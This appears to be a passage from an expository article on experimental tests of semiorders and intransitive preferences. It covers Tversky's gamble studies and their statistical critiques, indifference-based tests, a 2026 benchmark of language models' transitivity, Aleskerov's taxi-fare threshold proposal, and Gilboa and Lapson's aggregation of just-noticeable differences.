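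In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants scored on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in ability each of them ignored, and built new sets of applicants around those thresholds. Of the triples these students compared, 30.7% were intransitive. He calculated that weak transitivity would produce 19.9% intransitive triples and the lexicographic semiorder 30.2%.

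### Intransitive preferences or changing ones?

A person's majority choices over many trials can form a cycle even if their preferences are transitive on every trial. Suppose someone's ranking is x > y > z in a third of the trials, y > z > x in another third, and z > x > y in the rest. They will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time.

In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's analysis had overlooked this possibility. They tested whether each person's choices could come from a changing mixture of strict rankings. With up to five options, this is possible exactly when every three options satisfy

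p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

The person with three rankings passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the inequalities by a statistically significant amount. Tversky also overestimated the evidence against weak transitivity. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that his test used the wrong distribution, and that only one of the violations was significant under the correct one.

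Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each student compared every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. One set had Tversky's probabilities with prizes in 2007 dollars, another had gambles of equal expected value, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Of the 54 data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to the model.

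These results weaken the case for cycles, but they do not help us choose between weak orders and semiorders. Someone with a fixed semiorder who tosses a fair coin whenever they are indifferent has choice probabilities of 0, 50% or 100%. To break the inequality, they would need two of the preferences x P y, y P z and z P x, and either the third preference or indifference on the remaining pair. Transitivity of P rules this out, so this person passes the test even if their indifference is not transitive.

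Not everyone accepts the mixture model. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) also criticised Tversky's statistics for not allowing each participant to have a different true order. They assume that a person has one true set of preferences within each block of trials and sometimes makes random errors. In a later reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, Birnbaum contrasts this with their assumption that people draw a new ranking for each choice.

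Both sides doubt that lexicographic semiorders describe many people. Birnbaum (2010) devised three new tests of this whole family of models and found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any of the models. The eight students Tversky kept may have been unusual, because he had selected them for this pattern. He wanted to show that reliable cycles can occur and did not claim that they are common.

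### Letting people report indifference

A test of semiorders must let people report indifference as well as a preference for either option. Suppose a person's choices come from a changing mixture of weak orders. Any weak order that ties x with y and y with z also ties x with z. So if the person reports indifference 80% of the time for each of the first two pairs, they must report it at least 60% of the time for x and z. Someone with a fixed threshold could easily report indifference between x and z only 10% of the time. The options must also be close together, because a semiorder and a weak order agree when every difference is above the threshold.

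Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, found that people's choices fitted a model of variable weak orders. They recommend working on models consistent with weak orders over developing new intransitive ones. This is the best evidence that the simpler model is enough for choices of this kind and that semiorders are not needed. It does not refute semiorders, since every weak order is a semiorder and a mixture of semiorders would fit the same data.

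Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, also used three possible answers. They compared mixtures of weak orders with mixtures of lexicographic semiorders. These models differ in more than whether indifference is transitive, and a person with a single threshold on overall utility fits neither exactly. A result in favour of either model would therefore not show how well ordinary semiorders fit, although the comparison is sometimes taken for a test of them.

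In another study, *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students said which of two motives was more important to them, or that both were equally important. About 60% of the students never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%.

Of the 27 possible patterns for three motives, the study counts 13 as transitive (the weak orders) and 14 as intransitive. Of these 14, six are the pattern 2+1, which a semiorder allows; six have x P y and y P z with x I z; and two are cycles. Counting these three groups separately would make the study a test of semiorders. If thresholds cause most of the violations, 2+1 should be much more common than the other eight intransitive patterns combined.

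### Budgets and language models

Recent experiments have mostly gone back to offering only two answers. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 participants chose between ways of dividing a budget into three parts. Sixty-nine of them made transitive choices in every group of comparisons. One of the other seven chose a 25–50–25 split over 42–32–26 and 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, but 25–32–43 over 25–50–25.

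When the study compared transformed versions of the alternatives at three levels, only 26 participants kept the same order throughout. Changes in ranking were therefore far more common than cycles, which fits the view of Regenwetter and colleagues. Because participants picked one budget from each pair, the results do not show whether they were indifferent between similar budgets.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 language models Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. They read the choice probabilities directly from each model's output and averaged over both orders of presentation, because the models often favoured a gamble for its position. The models were all open-weight, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so the sample does not cover the strongest systems of 2026.

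Among 6,000 triples of gambles, 222 formed a cycle in the direction of the lexicographic semiorder, in which the models chose the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Another 108 formed a cycle in the opposite direction. One model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. Song and colleagues note that violations were far more frequent than in studies of people, including the one by Davis-Stober and colleagues.

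They also tested transitivity at cut-offs of 75% and 90%, which resembles constructing a semiorder from choice probabilities. Almost no model passed, but the result is hard to interpret. Under the stated condition, a model with no probability above 75% passes automatically, because it has no preferences that could conflict. Yet the few models that passed did so less often when a higher temperature setting pushed the probabilities towards 50%. The scoring therefore probably required preferences to be clear as well as transitive.

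### Aleskerov's taxi drivers

In 2006, Aleskerov noted that many experiments had tested the model with a constant threshold, but models with variable thresholds had not yet been confirmed. He suggested a test based on taxi fares he had observed in Istanbul between 1995 and 2001. When the meter showed 1.1 million lira, drivers often accepted 1 million so that they would not have to find change for larger notes.

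Aleskerov thought the driver's threshold would depend on the circumstances. It would probably shrink if getting change took less time, and it might depend on how long the ride had lasted and how much the driver had already earned. In his proposed experiment, a subject completes imaginary jobs for pay proportional to the time they take. The pay comes in large notes and the subject has no exact change, so they can either give up part of the money or spend time changing the notes and risk missing the next job. He hypothesizes that a threshold that varies with utility will predict the subject's decisions better than a constant one.

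Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it, and the later experiments on gambles, budgets and motives used other designs. The advantage of his experiment is that money provides a measured scale. Suppose a driver will give up at most 100,000 lira on a fare of 1.1 million. If the threshold is constant, the driver will refuse 5 million for a fare of 5.5 million. If the threshold is proportional to the fare, as in Weber's law, the driver will accept, because the loss is still one eleventh of the fare.

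In the taxi case, though, the threshold comes from the trouble of getting change, not from a limit on discrimination. The driver can see that 1.1 million is more than 1 million, and would take the larger sum if it were no trouble. An experiment could confirm that the amount of trouble varies without providing any evidence about just-noticeable differences.

### Adding up just-noticeable differences across people

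Preferences that form a weak order give no unit for comparing one person's gains with another's. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, show that semiorders can provide one. They study how semiorders over combinations of outcomes relate to semiorders over the separate outcomes. The outcomes can belong to different people, or to one person in different possible states of the world. For the one-person case, Gilboa and Lapson derive expected utility from weaker axioms than weak orders require.

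For a simple version with two people, let Ann and Ben each have a unit representation. A planner has a semiorder over combinations of their outcomes, with its own unit representation U. Suppose that utilities can vary continuously, that U depends continuously on Ann's and Ben's utilities, and that the planner follows one rule: if only one person's outcome changes, the planner prefers the change exactly when that person does. The weights then follow:

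1. If Ann's utility rises by more than 1, she prefers the change, so the planner does too, and U rises by more than 1.
2. If Ann's utility rises by 1 or less, she has no preference, so neither does the planner, and U rises by at most 1.
3. Because U is continuous, a rise of exactly 1 for Ann must raise U by exactly 1.
4. The same argument applies to Ben.

One just-noticeable difference for Ann therefore counts as much as one for Ben. If Ann loses two just-noticeable differences under a policy and Ben gains four, U rises by 2 and the planner prefers the policy. For gains that are not whole numbers, the argument does not require U to be an exact sum, but U must be close to the sum if it always rises with each person's utility.

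With weak orders, the same rule would barely restrict how the planner weighs Ann's and Ben's utilities. The planner could add the two utilities, or count Ben's a hundred times as much as Ann's, and would still agree with each person whenever only that person's outcome changed. This is one reason Gilboa and Lapson argue that weak orders are not a good approximation to semiorders.

The economist Francis Edgeworth had already proposed in 1881 that just-noticeable increases in pleasure should count equally for everyone. Under this rule, however, people who notice smaller changes count for more. Suppose Weber's law holds for money, and Ann notices changes of 2% or more while Ben notices only changes of 5% or more. Doubling their money is worth about 35 just-noticeable differences to Ann and 14 to Ben. A planner who divides $1,000 between them to get the highest total of just-noticeable differences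 would give Ann $711 and Ben $289.

Ben is less sensitive than Ann to small changes in the money, but he may enjoy or need it just as much. Treating their thresholds as equal units of welfare assumes that a barely noticeable improvement is equally good for both of them, and their preferences don't support that assumption. It comes from the planner's rule, which counts a change only if the person affected can notice it. Someone who thinks Ben's noticeable gains are larger can reject the rule, but then needs another way to compare his gains with Ann's.

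The relative weights here can also depend on the arbitrary cut-off. If both people's choices follow logistic curves, moving the cut-off from 75% to 90% doubles both thresholds and leaves the relative weights unchanged. If Ann's choices follow a logistic curve and Ben's follow a normal one, her threshold doubles but his grows by only 90%, so his weight relative to hers rises by about 5% even though neither person's choices have changed.
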